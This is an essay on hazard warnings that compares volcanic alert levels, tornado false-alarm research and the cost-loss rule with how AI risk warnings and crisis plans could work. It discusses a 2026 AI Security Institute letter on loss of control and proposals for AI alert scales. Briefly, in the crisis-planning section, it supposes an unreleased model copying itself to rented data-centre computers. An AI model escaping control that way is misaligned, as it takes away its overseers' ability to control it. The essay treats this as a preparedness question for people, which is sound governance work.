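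The cost-loss rule shows why assessing the danger and deciding what to do are separate jobs. Under the rule, people should evacuate when the chance of an eruption is higher than the cost of evacuating as a share of the losses it would prevent. If scientists put the chance of an eruption this week at 5 per cent, people should leave a village where that share is 2 per cent but stay in a city where it is 10 per cent. Volcanologists can estimate the chance of an eruption, but they have no special knowledge of the costs and losses, which depend on roads, harvests, hospital patients and the value that a society places on a life.

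Voters can also remove a mayor who judges these things badly, but they can't remove a seismologist. And once an observatory has called for an evacuation, it has a reason to want the volcano to erupt, or at least to delay admitting that it won't.

The main objection is that people often fail to act on a hazard warning that comes without advice. In 1990 the American researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed decades of research on public warnings and concluded that a message should tell people exactly what to do, as well as where the danger is and when to expect it. Impact-based weather warnings have had disappointing results for much the same reason. Officials need advice too, since few mayors will face more than one eruption in their careers, and they may not know what to do when told of "increasing long-period seismicity".

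Another objection comes from philosophy. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because they have to decide when the evidence for a claim is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject claims, and can instead report a probability and let others act on it. A volcanologist can follow Jeffrey's advice by publishing a percentage, but not when choosing between alert levels 3 and 4, because that choice requires a view on how much evidence is enough.

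### Guadeloupe, Ruiz and Pinatubo

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to throw out steam and ash on 8 July 1976, after months of earthquakes. The authorities had reason to worry, because Mont Pelée on nearby Martinique had killed about 28,000 people in 1902. Scientists disagreed about whether fresh magma was rising or steam alone was driving the explosions. Robert Brousse, a geologist from the university at Orsay, reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant magma. Haroun Tazieff, the most famous volcanologist in France, insisted that it was only steam and that the population was in no danger. Tazieff then left for an expedition to Ecuador. Claude Allègre, who directed the Paris institute where Tazieff worked, sided with Brousse.

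The decision belonged to the prefect, the French state's representative on the island. On 15 August he ordered about 73,000 people to leave, and many could not return for three and a half months. The scientists kept arguing in newspapers and on television, and Tazieff attacked both the evacuation and the evidence for it. In November an international panel under the American geophysicist Frank Press found no convincing sign of fresh magma in the ash, and no major eruption occurred.

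Formally, scientists advised and a civil authority decided, as IAVCEI's task group later proposed. In practice, the prefect had to choose publicly between rival experts. His decision to evacuate was more defensible than its reputation suggests. Later research indicates that magma probably rose and then stalled. In 2014, Thea Hincks and colleagues reanalysed the monitoring data and concluded that a formal weighing of the evidence would have supported evacuation. Guadeloupe lacked a procedure that made the scientists examine the same ash together before they spoke to reporters. They could still have published their disagreement, but limited it to the glass and magma, and the prefect could then have weighed it against the consequences of being wrong.

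Nine years later, scientists at Nevado del Ruiz, a high, ice-capped volcano in Colombia, agreed that a sizeable eruption was certain to cause mudflows. Unrest had begun there in late 1984. In October 1985 the national geological institute, INGEOMINAS, presented a hazard map that showed mudflows running down the valleys and over the town of Armero, where mudflows had killed people in 1845. Critics in the region called the map alarmist, and the geologists were still revising it when the volcano erupted.

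Ash began to fall on Armero on the afternoon of 13 November. Officials in the provincial capital discussed an evacuation, while the town's priest and its radio station urged people to stay calm. The main eruption began just after nine that night and melted part of the ice cap, causing mudflows. They took more than two hours to reach Armero, and higher ground was within walking distance of the town. About 23,000 people died, most of them in Armero.

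INGEOMINAS knew where the mud would go, and the mayor knew that his town was in danger. But nobody had settled which observation should start an evacuation, or who would give the order if the phones and electricity failed. The American geologist Barry Voight, who reconstructed the disaster, blamed "cumulative human error" and thought the authorities had been unwilling to pay for an evacuation that might prove unnecessary. The scientists had mapped the hazard correctly five weeks ahead, but the map didn't show when to evacuate, and they left that decision to officials.

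In response to the disaster, the United States set up a team of volcanologists to help other countries in a crisis, and IAVCEI commissioned the French film-maker and volcanologist Maurice Krafft to make a video that showed officials what eruptions do. The team and the video both reached the Philippines in the spring of 1991, after steam explosions at Mount Pinatubo on 2 April. Pinatubo had not erupted for about 500 years, and many people nearby did not know it was a volcano. Some local leaders doubted the scientists until they saw Krafft's footage of glowing avalanches and buried towns.

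The Philippine volcano institute, PHIVOLCS, and the American team worked together from Clark Air Base, a large US base near the mountain. In mid-May they issued a five-level alert scale. Level 3 meant an eruption was possible within two weeks, level 4 meant one was possible within 24 hours, and level 5 meant one was in progress. PHIVOLCS also recommended how far from the summit people should stay. It declared level 3 on 5 June, level 4 on 7 June and level 5 on 9 June. Governors and mayors ordered the civilian evacuations, and the commander at Clark evacuated about 14,500 people by road on 10 June.

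The largest eruption, on 15 June, was one of the biggest of the twentieth century. By then about 60,000 people had left the area within 30 kilometres of the summit. Several hundred people died, many of them when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon, and disease later killed others in the evacuation camps. The two institutes estimated that the warnings saved at least 5,000 lives.

The scientists at Pinatubo had no more legal power than those at Ruiz, but their advice was better timed, and it was more usable because a mayor can act on "everyone within 20 kilometres" without understanding seismology. They were also lucky that the unrest grew steadily enough for the team to move up its own alert scale in order, and that the US Air Force had vehicles, money and a strong interest in the forecast. Newhall and the head of PHIVOLCS, Raymundo Punongbayan, later called their account of the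 crisis "The narrow margin of successful volcanic-risk mitigation". Pinatubo shows that scientists can recommend a protective measure without taking over the decision, though one success under favourable conditions cannot prove that advice should always accompany a hazard assessment.

### How alert levels work

Most volcano observatories now use a scale like Pinatubo's. The US Geological Survey has four levels for people on the ground: normal, advisory, watch and warning. "Advisory" means unrest above the volcano's usual background. "Watch" means either that the unrest is growing and an eruption has become more likely, or that a minor eruption is under way. A separate colour code serves aviation, because an eruption on an uninhabited Alaskan island may threaten only airline passengers.

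Changes in earthquakes, gas and the shape of the ground can all lead scientists to raise the alert level. Few observatories set a number that automatically triggers a change, since fifty small earthquakes a day would be alarming at one volcano and ordinary at another. Instead, staff meet to judge the data against the volcano's own past behaviour. Lowering the level is also hard, because volcanoes sometimes go quiet shortly before they explode. The team at Pinatubo therefore adopted a rule that, after activity dropped, it would wait a week before going from level 4 to 3, and 72 hours before going from 3 to 2.

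Countries differ in whether each alert level is tied to a particular action. In Japan it usually is. When Kuchinoerabu, a small island volcano, erupted on the morning of 29 May 2015, the Japan Meteorological Agency raised the alert to level 5 within minutes, and all of the roughly 140 people on the island left by boat and helicopter the same day. They had a plan and knew what level 5 meant. Indonesia's agency publishes with each alert level a distance to keep from the crater, but local officials enforce it.

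New Zealand's volcanic alert scale describes what a volcano is doing and leaves the response to others. Levels 1 and 2 cover unrest, and levels 3 to 5 cover eruptions of increasing size. On 18 November 2019, scientists raised Whakaari, a volcanic island popular with tourists, to level 2, the highest level for a volcano that is not erupting. Tour companies kept taking visitors to the crater, and an eruption on 9 December killed 22 people. The scientists had accurately reported the increased unrest, but no authority had decided in advance to close the island at level 2.

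Attaching an action to every alert level creates a difficulty, because scientists then know what will happen if they raise the level. Carina Fearnley, a British researcher, interviewed staff at the five US volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009. She found that they struggled to interpret complicated data, and that their decisions to change the level involved negotiation over social and environmental risks as well as the state of the volcano, even though US levels prescribe no particular response. Sally Potter's research on the New Zealand scale also found that scientists considered more than the criteria printed in the table.

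These scientists may have been acting reasonably, since it is sensible to be surer before raising a level if doing so will close an airport, as Rudner would have predicted. But an official who reads "level 2" takes it for a pure measurement and then weighs the disruption of closing the airport a second time, so the same disruption counts twice against acting. The Italian volcanologist Paolo Papale argued in 2017 that scientists should supply probabilities and let whoever is responsible for the response declare alert levels. That would remove the double counting where scientists can estimate a probability, but it would also let a minister declare level 3 to avoid the consequences of level 4.

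### AISI's letter as an official warning

The four-page letter that Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 is the closest any government body has come to an official warning about loss of control. *Burnham* (Self, 2026), a report for Politics.co.uk, quotes it more fully than other press accounts do. The directors inferred the danger, which they could not measure, from an observable change in how AI is developed. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

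The letter also covered the growth of AI's cyber abilities. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had once estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened that estimate to under five months. Volcanologists also work with evidence in which the rate of change matters as much as the latest reading.

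The directors gave no probability for the main danger, writing only that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The wording is honest, but a reader could take it to mean a 10 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance, and the cost-loss rule might give opposite answers for the two. It is also unclear whether anyone could defend a number for such an event. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, added that progress could slow down as well as speed up, and noted that people still set research priorities at the companies and judge which results to pursue.

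The directors' stated uncertainty weakened as others repeated their message. Burnham read their sentence to MPs with its qualification intact, and told them that he did not wish to be alarmist and that the outlook was not "all doom", as The Straits Times reported. The Prime Minister's Office left "highly uncertain" out of its press release. The Associated Press story on ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), reported only that the institute "is not certain". Woollacott's headline had AI operating without human control "soon". All four news reports mentioned Burnham in the headline, and none mentioned the institute there. His phrase "dangerous tipping point" shaped the coverage more than anything the directors had written.

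The order of publication also favoured him. His office put its press release online at 3.14 that afternoon and the letter about ten minutes later, so journalists could read the government's interpretation before the evidence. The office says he had asked the institute to publish the letter. If a weather service sent its red warnings to a minister for release, people would soon ask about the warnings that were sent but never published.

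When he announced the cabinet committee, Burnham also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 and to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would be based on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

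Other measures concerned cyber-attacks. A recent attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, and his office pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. Combining these measures with the others may have confused people about the danger, because criminals who use AI to attack a benefits system are misusing it, while the directors were mainly concerned about whether people could keep control of AI at all. None of the measures limits how a company trains or releases a model.

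The American government was unreceptive to the warning. ABC News contrasted it with a September post in which President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. American companies develop most of the leading models, so Burnham could fully accept his scientists' assessment and still be unable to order the equivalent of an evacuation.

The passages that Burnham and the press quoted can be compared with the alert for Pinatubo on 7 June 1991.

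| | Pinatubo, 7 June 1991 | AISI's letter, 29 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 on a scale that ends at 5 | No scale; a belief held with high uncertainty |
| Time window | Eruption possible within 24 hours | None; progress "could now move extremely quickly" |
| Trigger for change | Up when an eruption starts; down only after a week of weaker activity | None; clear evidence may come only after a sharp acceleration has begun |
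| Advice | Leave the area within 20 kilometres | None for the public; the government set out its own measures |
| Next update | The following day | No date |

Some of these gaps exist because the directors were briefing a prime minister and didn't need to tell the public where to go. In most respects they followed the volcanologists' rule by stating the hazard and leaving the decision to a politician. The missing time window is also excusable, because PHIVOLCS could draw on records of other volcanoes, while there are no records of earlier intelligence explosions.

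The missing update date is harder to excuse, since fixing it would take almost no work. A reader in March 2027 who hears nothing more from the institute will not know whether the danger has passed, continued or grown. The institute could promise a short statement every month, including months when nothing has changed.

The entry about triggers raises a deeper problem, because an alert scale works only if there are signs before the event, and the directors warned that there might be none clear enough to use. But their own primer suggests some partial signs. If people still choose the research priorities and judge the results, a company that handed those decisions to AI would have passed a threshold that outsiders could define, and could verify with the company's permission.

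The AI Security Institute does recommend measures in other publications. In October its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices and controls that the institute considered most urgent, partly because risks were now appearing while companies were still developing their models. The institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to work out good practice with the developers. PHIVOLCS also made recommendations rather than giving orders, but it addressed particular mayors about particular villages. The institute's advice was for the industry in general and did not tell any one company to stop what it was doing that week.

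### Alert levels and crisis plans for AI

Several people have proposed scales that would link an assessment to a response. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have to test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Examiners stationed inside AI companies would check the safeguards.

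The framework is based on the categories of nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of laboratories. Biosafety levels set the everyday precautions for handling a virus, whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a volcanic alert is issued to warn people that conditions have changed. A country worried about AI would need both, because a model with proper safeguards can still escape, and the officials responding will need to know how bad the situation is at the time. The five severity levels that the Institute for Security and Technology proposed for loss of control are closer to an alert.

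Any scale needs boundaries that people can recognise. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for the same institute, Jackson tries to separate routine AI development from true self-improvement and to identify which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Most leading developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a threshold set at "AI helps to build AI" would have been triggered long ago, while one set at "no human is involved" might be triggered too late.

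AI developers have for some years made "if-then commitments", in which a company states in advance which safeguards it will apply if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. This cautious decision suggests that a commitment made in advance can work when the evidence is unclear. But Anthropic set the thresholds, tested the model and decided on the response itself. Volcanologists try to divide these three jobs between at least two organisations.

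*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers' thresholds differ widely and that no outsider can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Governments may also argue about where a threshold lies until it is too late to use it. The paper therefore suggests that governments put less effort into ranking the dangers and more into finding out what they could do about them. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below once in 100,000 years. Pandemic influenza headed the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for a disease such as Covid-19, which people can spread without having symptoms.

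Alternatively, officials can start from a specific situation, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers in a commercial data centre. They can ask who would notice, which department would take charge, whom it would consult and whether anyone has the legal power to make the data centre's owner switch the machines off. They can answer all of these questions today without agreeing on how likely such an escape is. In Armero, the equivalent questions had no answers on the night of the eruption.

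Mengesha and colleagues turn this into a method. They built scenarios for four threats: biological attack, cyber-attack, loss of control and the concentration of power. The scenarios for each threat use three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight possible combinations. The researchers then listed 65 abilities a government might need. For each scenario, raters judge whether an ability would apply, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They then score how well it would work and what damage it might do to others.

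The pilot's results are only hints, because it covered 13 of the 65 abilities and the researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each. Existing institutions seemed able to handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis at short notice, but were much less ready for loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute, so one gap could defeat the whole response. Mobilising institutions and coordinating with other countries were useful in the widest range of cases. Under a stricter test, which counted only measures that would stop the crisis, containing a model already in use passed in about a third of the scenarios and mobilising institutions in only 4 per cent, so a government that prepared only to mobilise and coordinate would neglect the ability most likely to end the crisis.

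Such a plan could solve part of AISI's problem of giving advice. Ministers would agree with the institute beforehand on what each alert level triggers, much as Japanese towns do with their meteorological agency. A middle level might put data-centre operators on notice and require the largest developers to report daily. The highest might allow a named minister to order a shutdown, if parliament had granted that power. When the institute declared a level, everyone would know what it meant, and the scientists would not have to tell the prime minister what to do.

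The institute would also feel the pressure that Fearnley found at the American observatories, probably more strongly, because raising the level could cost a company billions of pounds. Publishing the observations separately from the level would help outsiders notice if the institute had held back from raising it. Ministers should be free to do less than the plan provides, since they may know something the testers don't, but they should have to give parliament their reasons the same day. In Groningen, the minister asked for more research and gas production continued for years. A deadline for a public answer would have stopped him from waiting for another study before deciding, even if he still chose to let production continue.

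## How much do false alarms cost?

Even if ministers and scientists agree beforehand what each alert level will trigger, somebody still has to decide how likely an event must be before the level is raised. A lower threshold brings more false alarms, which cost money and may make people slower to respond next time. The usual starting point is the cost-loss rule, which often gives a much lower threshold than people expect.

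### Deriving the rule

Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss that protection would prevent, and p the probability of the event. People who protect themselves pay C whether or not the event happens. People who do nothing lose L if it happens, which averages p × L over many such occasions. Protection is the cheaper choice when

C < p × L, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

If protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth buying whenever the probability of the event exceeds 1 per cent. Suppose the probability is 2 per cent on each of 1,000 occasions. About 20 events will happen, and without protection they will cost about 2,000. Protecting people every time costs 1,000, half as much. About 980 of the 1,000 warnings will be false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 98 per cent, even though the forecasts are accurate and the policy is right.

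*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy's cry costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry out whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. As many as nine in ten of his cries could then be false alarms, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three.

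In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on an internet forum, a boy warns of a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf on the first day and decide that his probabilities are wrong, but they have too little evidence to judge him. Even if 5 per cent is correct every time, the chance of 14 warnings without a wolf is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent.

The simple rule assumes that a warning burdens everybody equally. A family with a car can leave a town easily, while a hospital may endanger patients by moving them, so a single public warning will come too late for some people and too early for others. The burden may also fall on people who don't benefit. A hotel owner near a restless volcano loses bookings so that visitors can stay safe.

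The rule also treats each occasion separately. Someone who has spent their savings on motel rooms during two evacuations may be unable to afford a third, however much they trust the forecast. And if each false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning, C understates the harm of a false alarm, and the agency should warn less often than the rule suggests. How much less depends on the strength of this "cry-wolf effect". Researchers have looked for it mainly in American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

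### Do people stop listening?

The most worrying evidence comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, after the researchers allowed for other differences such as tornado strength and warning length. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, there were 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. But these records do not show what people did when they heard the warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

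*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports on 804 telephone interviews with households, conducted within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with a higher official false alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that in a county with a ratio ten percentage points higher, a household's odds of taking any protective action would be about 18 per cent lower, and its odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing would be about 39 per cent lower.

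Yet most of the same people thought false alarms were infrequent. Almost 65 per cent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the official false alarm ratio was above one-half in most of the counties. The official ratio did not predict the answers once the researchers accounted for other factors. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system produced more false alarms or missed more events trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less inclined to respond to an imagined future warning. An agency that raises its warning threshold to look more reliable may therefore gain trust from fewer false alarms but lose it again by missing more events.

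A larger study found no sign that official false alarm ratios made people complacent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in 12 south-eastern states. On average, respondents thought 39 per cent of local tornado warnings were false alarms. The official figure was about 87 per cent, and the perceived and official ratios were not correlated. Neither the official ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a past warning. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

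Respondents felt mostly relief and gratitude when a warning came to nothing. About 58 per cent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, but 44 per cent said it would make them more critical, and 38 per cent said they would second-guess the next warning. Some respondents agreed with more than one of these statements.

Experiments avoid some problems with surveys because the researchers control who receives the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of virtual money and an untreated frost cost $5,000, so under the cost-loss rule salting was worthwhile whenever the probability of frost was above 20 per cent. The students received advice from a computer, and the rate of false alarms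 varied between groups.

When the computer followed the rule, 64 per cent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. When it recommended salting at a 10 per cent probability of frost, the figure rose to 68 per cent, and students followed the advice less and made worse decisions. Cutting false alarms slightly, by raising the threshold to 30 per cent, had no significant effect. Telling students the probability of frost along with the advice improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

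*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) randomly assigned people in Britain to accurate or misleading forecasts over a series of imaginary seasons. One group had false alarms in almost half of the seasons because its forecasts exaggerated the danger, and another had missed events about as often. At the end, people who had seen many false alarms spent less on protection when they received a warning, while those who had seen many missed events spent more, with or without a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the probability given in the forecast.

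### Why the results differ

The studies used the phrase "false alarm" for different things and measured the response in different ways.

| Study | How the researchers measured false alarms | How they measured the response |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio for the area | Deaths and injuries |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official county ratio, and people's impressions | What households said they had done in the past month or so |
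| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impressions | Trust, and intentions in an imagined emergency |
| Lim and colleagues | Official county ratio, and people's impressions | Whether people remembered acting |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Rate set by the experimenters | Decisions in a game |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Rate set by the experimenters | Spending in a game |

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as correct if a tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, even though people ten miles away may have sheltered for half an hour and seen only rain. Nobody tells the public afterwards which warnings were false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning that did not work out, 35 per cent described a warning issued without good cause, and 7 per cent described a siren test or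 malfunction. People who define false alarms differently will give different counts of them.

People's impressions of how often alarms are false may result from their behaviour as well as influence it. People who go down to the basement for every warning have more reason to remember the false ones than people who ignore the siren. That could explain the surprising finding that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act.

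The official ratios have limitations too. About 30 per cent of the people in the south-eastern surveys lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. With so little difference between counties, the surveys could easily have missed a real effect. Trainor and colleagues studied more varied counties but only 17 events, so their finding depends on a small number of places, however many households they called. It is also hard to see how the official ratio could change people's behaviour if they don't notice it. They may pick up habits from neighbours, or the ratio may reflect something else about those counties, such as weaker storms.

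False alarms probably reduce people's response to warnings somewhat, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Surveys give the strongest reasons to doubt the effect, but they rely on memory. The strongest evidence for it comes from casualty data, which do not record how people behaved. The experiments consistently found a modest effect, though the false alarm rates in the road-salting game ranged only from about 53 to 68 per cent. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* (2025) notes that most studies of public warnings cover a single country or event, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

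People are less forgiving when the alarm itself is broken. Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, has had several false alarms from its evacuation sirens. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents who never came, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The residents had good reason to stop responding, because a siren that sounds at random provides no information about the dam. Tornado warnings are still informative when three in four are false alarms, because they identify storms far more dangerous than usual.

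### The notice at Mammoth Lakes

A false alarm can be expensive even if everyone keeps heeding warnings. The ski resort of Mammoth Lakes, in eastern California, sits on the edge of a large volcanic basin called the Long Valley caldera. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 shook the area in May 1980, a week after Mount St Helens erupted in Washington State. Surveyors then found that the middle of the caldera had risen by about 25 centimetres. In late May 1982, after more earthquakes, the US Geological Survey issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard". A notice was the lowest of the agency's three alert levels, below a watch and a warning, and this one did not predict an eruption.

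The Los Angeles Times reported the notice before the Survey had told local officials, just before the holiday weekend that opens the summer season. Businesses closed over the following months, and by some accounts house prices eventually fell by about 40 per cent. Residents called the agency the "US Guessing Society". The recession and high mortgage rates were also hurting resorts, so the notice did not cause the whole decline. In 1990 the economist Richard Bernknopf and two colleagues concluded that the notice had reduced investment and property values but had not affected the number of visitors. They thought that stating the probability of an eruption over time would have avoided some of the unnecessary disruption.

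The danger was real. In January 1983 another swarm of earthquakes began, and scientists believe magma rose to within a few kilometres of the surface before stopping. The town had only one road out, so the authorities built a second as an escape route, later called the Mammoth Scenic Loop.

Later in 1983, the Survey abolished the two lower levels, which ended the notice, and kept only the formal warning. That spared other towns a vague announcement but left scientists without an official way to express moderate concern. In the 1990s the Survey worked with state and local officials on a graded plan for the caldera, with stages labelled by letters at first and by colours from 1997. The plan set out what scientists would do at each stage and whom they would call. The scientists also got to know the town's officials, who no longer had to learn about the volcano from a newspaper. When thousands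 of earthquakes shook the caldera in late 1997, the code stayed at green, and the town avoided a repeat of 1982.

The 1982 notice gave no probability or end date, so buyers could not tell how much less to pay for a house or when the danger would be over. Japan's Nankai earthquake advisory of August 2024, by contrast, expired after a week. Property owners in Mammoth Lakes also bore most of the cost of information that was useful to every visitor, so even a notice that satisfied the cost-loss rule for the country as a whole could have left them worse off.

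### When fewer warnings protect more people

If false alarms do make people less likely to respond, an agency can sometimes protect more people by warning them less often. Suppose the invented flood agency doubled its warnings and caught 48 floods instead of 40, while its false alarm ratio rose from 60 to 76 per cent. The extra warnings would protect more people unless the share who respond fell below about 83 per cent (40 ÷ 48) of its earlier level.

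The tornado research gives two very different estimates of that fall. Suppose that 70 per cent of people respond under the narrower policy, which is equivalent to protecting everyone in 28 floods. If the response falls as quickly as Trainor and colleagues estimated for taking any action, it drops to about 63 per cent under the wider policy, equivalent to 30 floods. If it falls as quickly as they estimated for taking shelter, it drops to about 52 per cent, equivalent to 25 floods. The wider policy therefore gives more protection under the first estimate and less under the second, before counting the cost of 92 more false alarms. People may respond to floods differently from tornadoes, but an agency would need to know how its own public responds to false alarms before choosing a policy.

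Roulston and Smith built a general model of this problem. In its simplest form, every forecast probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common, protection costs almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold for warning. If the agency warns at 30 per cent, for example, 30 per cent of people respond. With a threshold t, a share 1 − t² of all events comes after a warning, so

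share of losses prevented = t × (1 − t²)

The best threshold is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58 per cent, which prevents 38 per cent of the losses. A threshold of 10 per cent prevents about 10 per cent of them, and one of 90 per cent prevents about 17 per cent. The basic cost-loss rule would have set the threshold close to zero. Roulston and Smith point out that the Met Office then used a 60 per cent threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high unless people dislike false alarms.

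The advantage depends on having confident forecasts. In a version with more realistic probabilities and a cost-loss ratio of 1 per cent, raising the threshold to about 30 per cent cut the total cost by more than half when high probabilities were common and people were only mildly intolerant of false alarms. When high probabilities were rare and people were very intolerant, the best threshold saved less than 5 per cent, because those people would respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters could hardly ever give.

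In 2022 Yohei Sawada and two colleagues published a model that followed floods, people's memories of them and their trust in warnings over many years. Trust made more difference in places with strong flood defences, where floods were rare, than in places that flooded often, because people who remember a recent flood need less persuading. The model also suggested that trust becomes more important as forecasts improve, because people who ignore warnings don't benefit from better forecasts.

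An AI assessor can seldom make a confident forecast, and nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. If it warned only when it was nearly certain, it would say almost nothing, but frequent warnings would test the patience of people with no experience of the danger. It could instead publish a probability or a range with its advice, an approach the road-salting experiment supports.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a further reason to give both a recommendation and a probability. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Plain recommendations were better at persuading them to stick with the choice that was usually right. Probabilities were better at persuading them to depart from it, because recommendations sounded certain and lost credibility when wrong. Giving students both captured most of the benefits. Probabilities are therefore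 relevant to AI warnings, since a body that issues one is nearly always asking a company or minister to depart from what they were going to do.

### A different threshold for each action

Under the cost-loss rule, whether the evidence of danger from an AI model is strong enough depends on the measure it is meant to justify. People often argue about the evidence without naming a measure. The invented figures below are for a model that might help someone cause a disaster costing £20 billion.

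| Action | Cost | Chance it would prevent the disaster | Loss it prevents | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing before release | £20 million | 20% | £4 billion | 0.5% | – |
| Delay to strengthen safeguards | £500 million | 50% | £10 billion | 5% | 8% |
| Halt | £5 billion | 95% | £19 billion | 26% | 50% |

The last column matters because a halt has to be better than a delay as well as better than doing nothing. A halt costs £4.5 billion more than a delay and prevents another £9 billion of losses, so it is worth the extra money only if the disaster is more likely than not. An assessor that compared each measure only with doing nothing would recommend drastic action too early.

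Experts who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a measure. If their estimates for this model ranged from 1 to 7 per cent, all of them should support more testing and none should support a halt. Some would prefer a delay to doing nothing, but none would prefer it to testing. The assessor could publish the range and recommend the tests without resolving their disagreement. This works less well for the largest disasters. If the loss were a thousand times greater, every threshold would be a thousand times lower, and an assessor following the rule would recommend a halt at a probability of 0.05 per cent, which nobody can reliably distinguish from zero.

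The thresholds also depend on what other companies do. Suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, so that halting this one has only a 25 per cent chance of preventing the disaster. Even if the warning is correct, the halt then prevents an expected loss of only £5 billion, which equals its cost, so it is never worthwhile on its own. Open-weight models soon catch up too, so a halt by one developer may only delay the danger. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair their systems.

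False alarms that lead only to minor precautions do little harm to an assessor's reputation. If the assessor asks for two more weeks of tests and they find nothing, few people outside the company will hear about it. At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, nearly all such requests will turn out to have been unnecessary. But a halt that seems unnecessary afterwards will lead to lost jobs and investment, and the company's lawyers and lobbyists will make sure that ministers remember it. As in Mammoth Lakes, the losses fall on a few identifiable people while the benefit is spread across the public.

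There is hardly any direct evidence about false alarms in AI governance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen. That is plausible, but the tornado studies are a poor guide to how large these effects would be, because they concern millions of households that have minutes to react and cannot question the forecaster. An AI assessor's main audience is a few companies and governments that can ask to see the evidence. They should be better than households at telling a reasonable warning from a careless one, although a company may have a financial reason to call a reasonable warning careless.

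Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had committed. A company might have to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act. The registry is meant to help organisations coordinate in a crisis, but it could also improve the cost-loss calculation. A developer that had already stated how it would carry out a three-month delay, and what that would take, could not easily claim after a warning that the delay would cost ten times as much.

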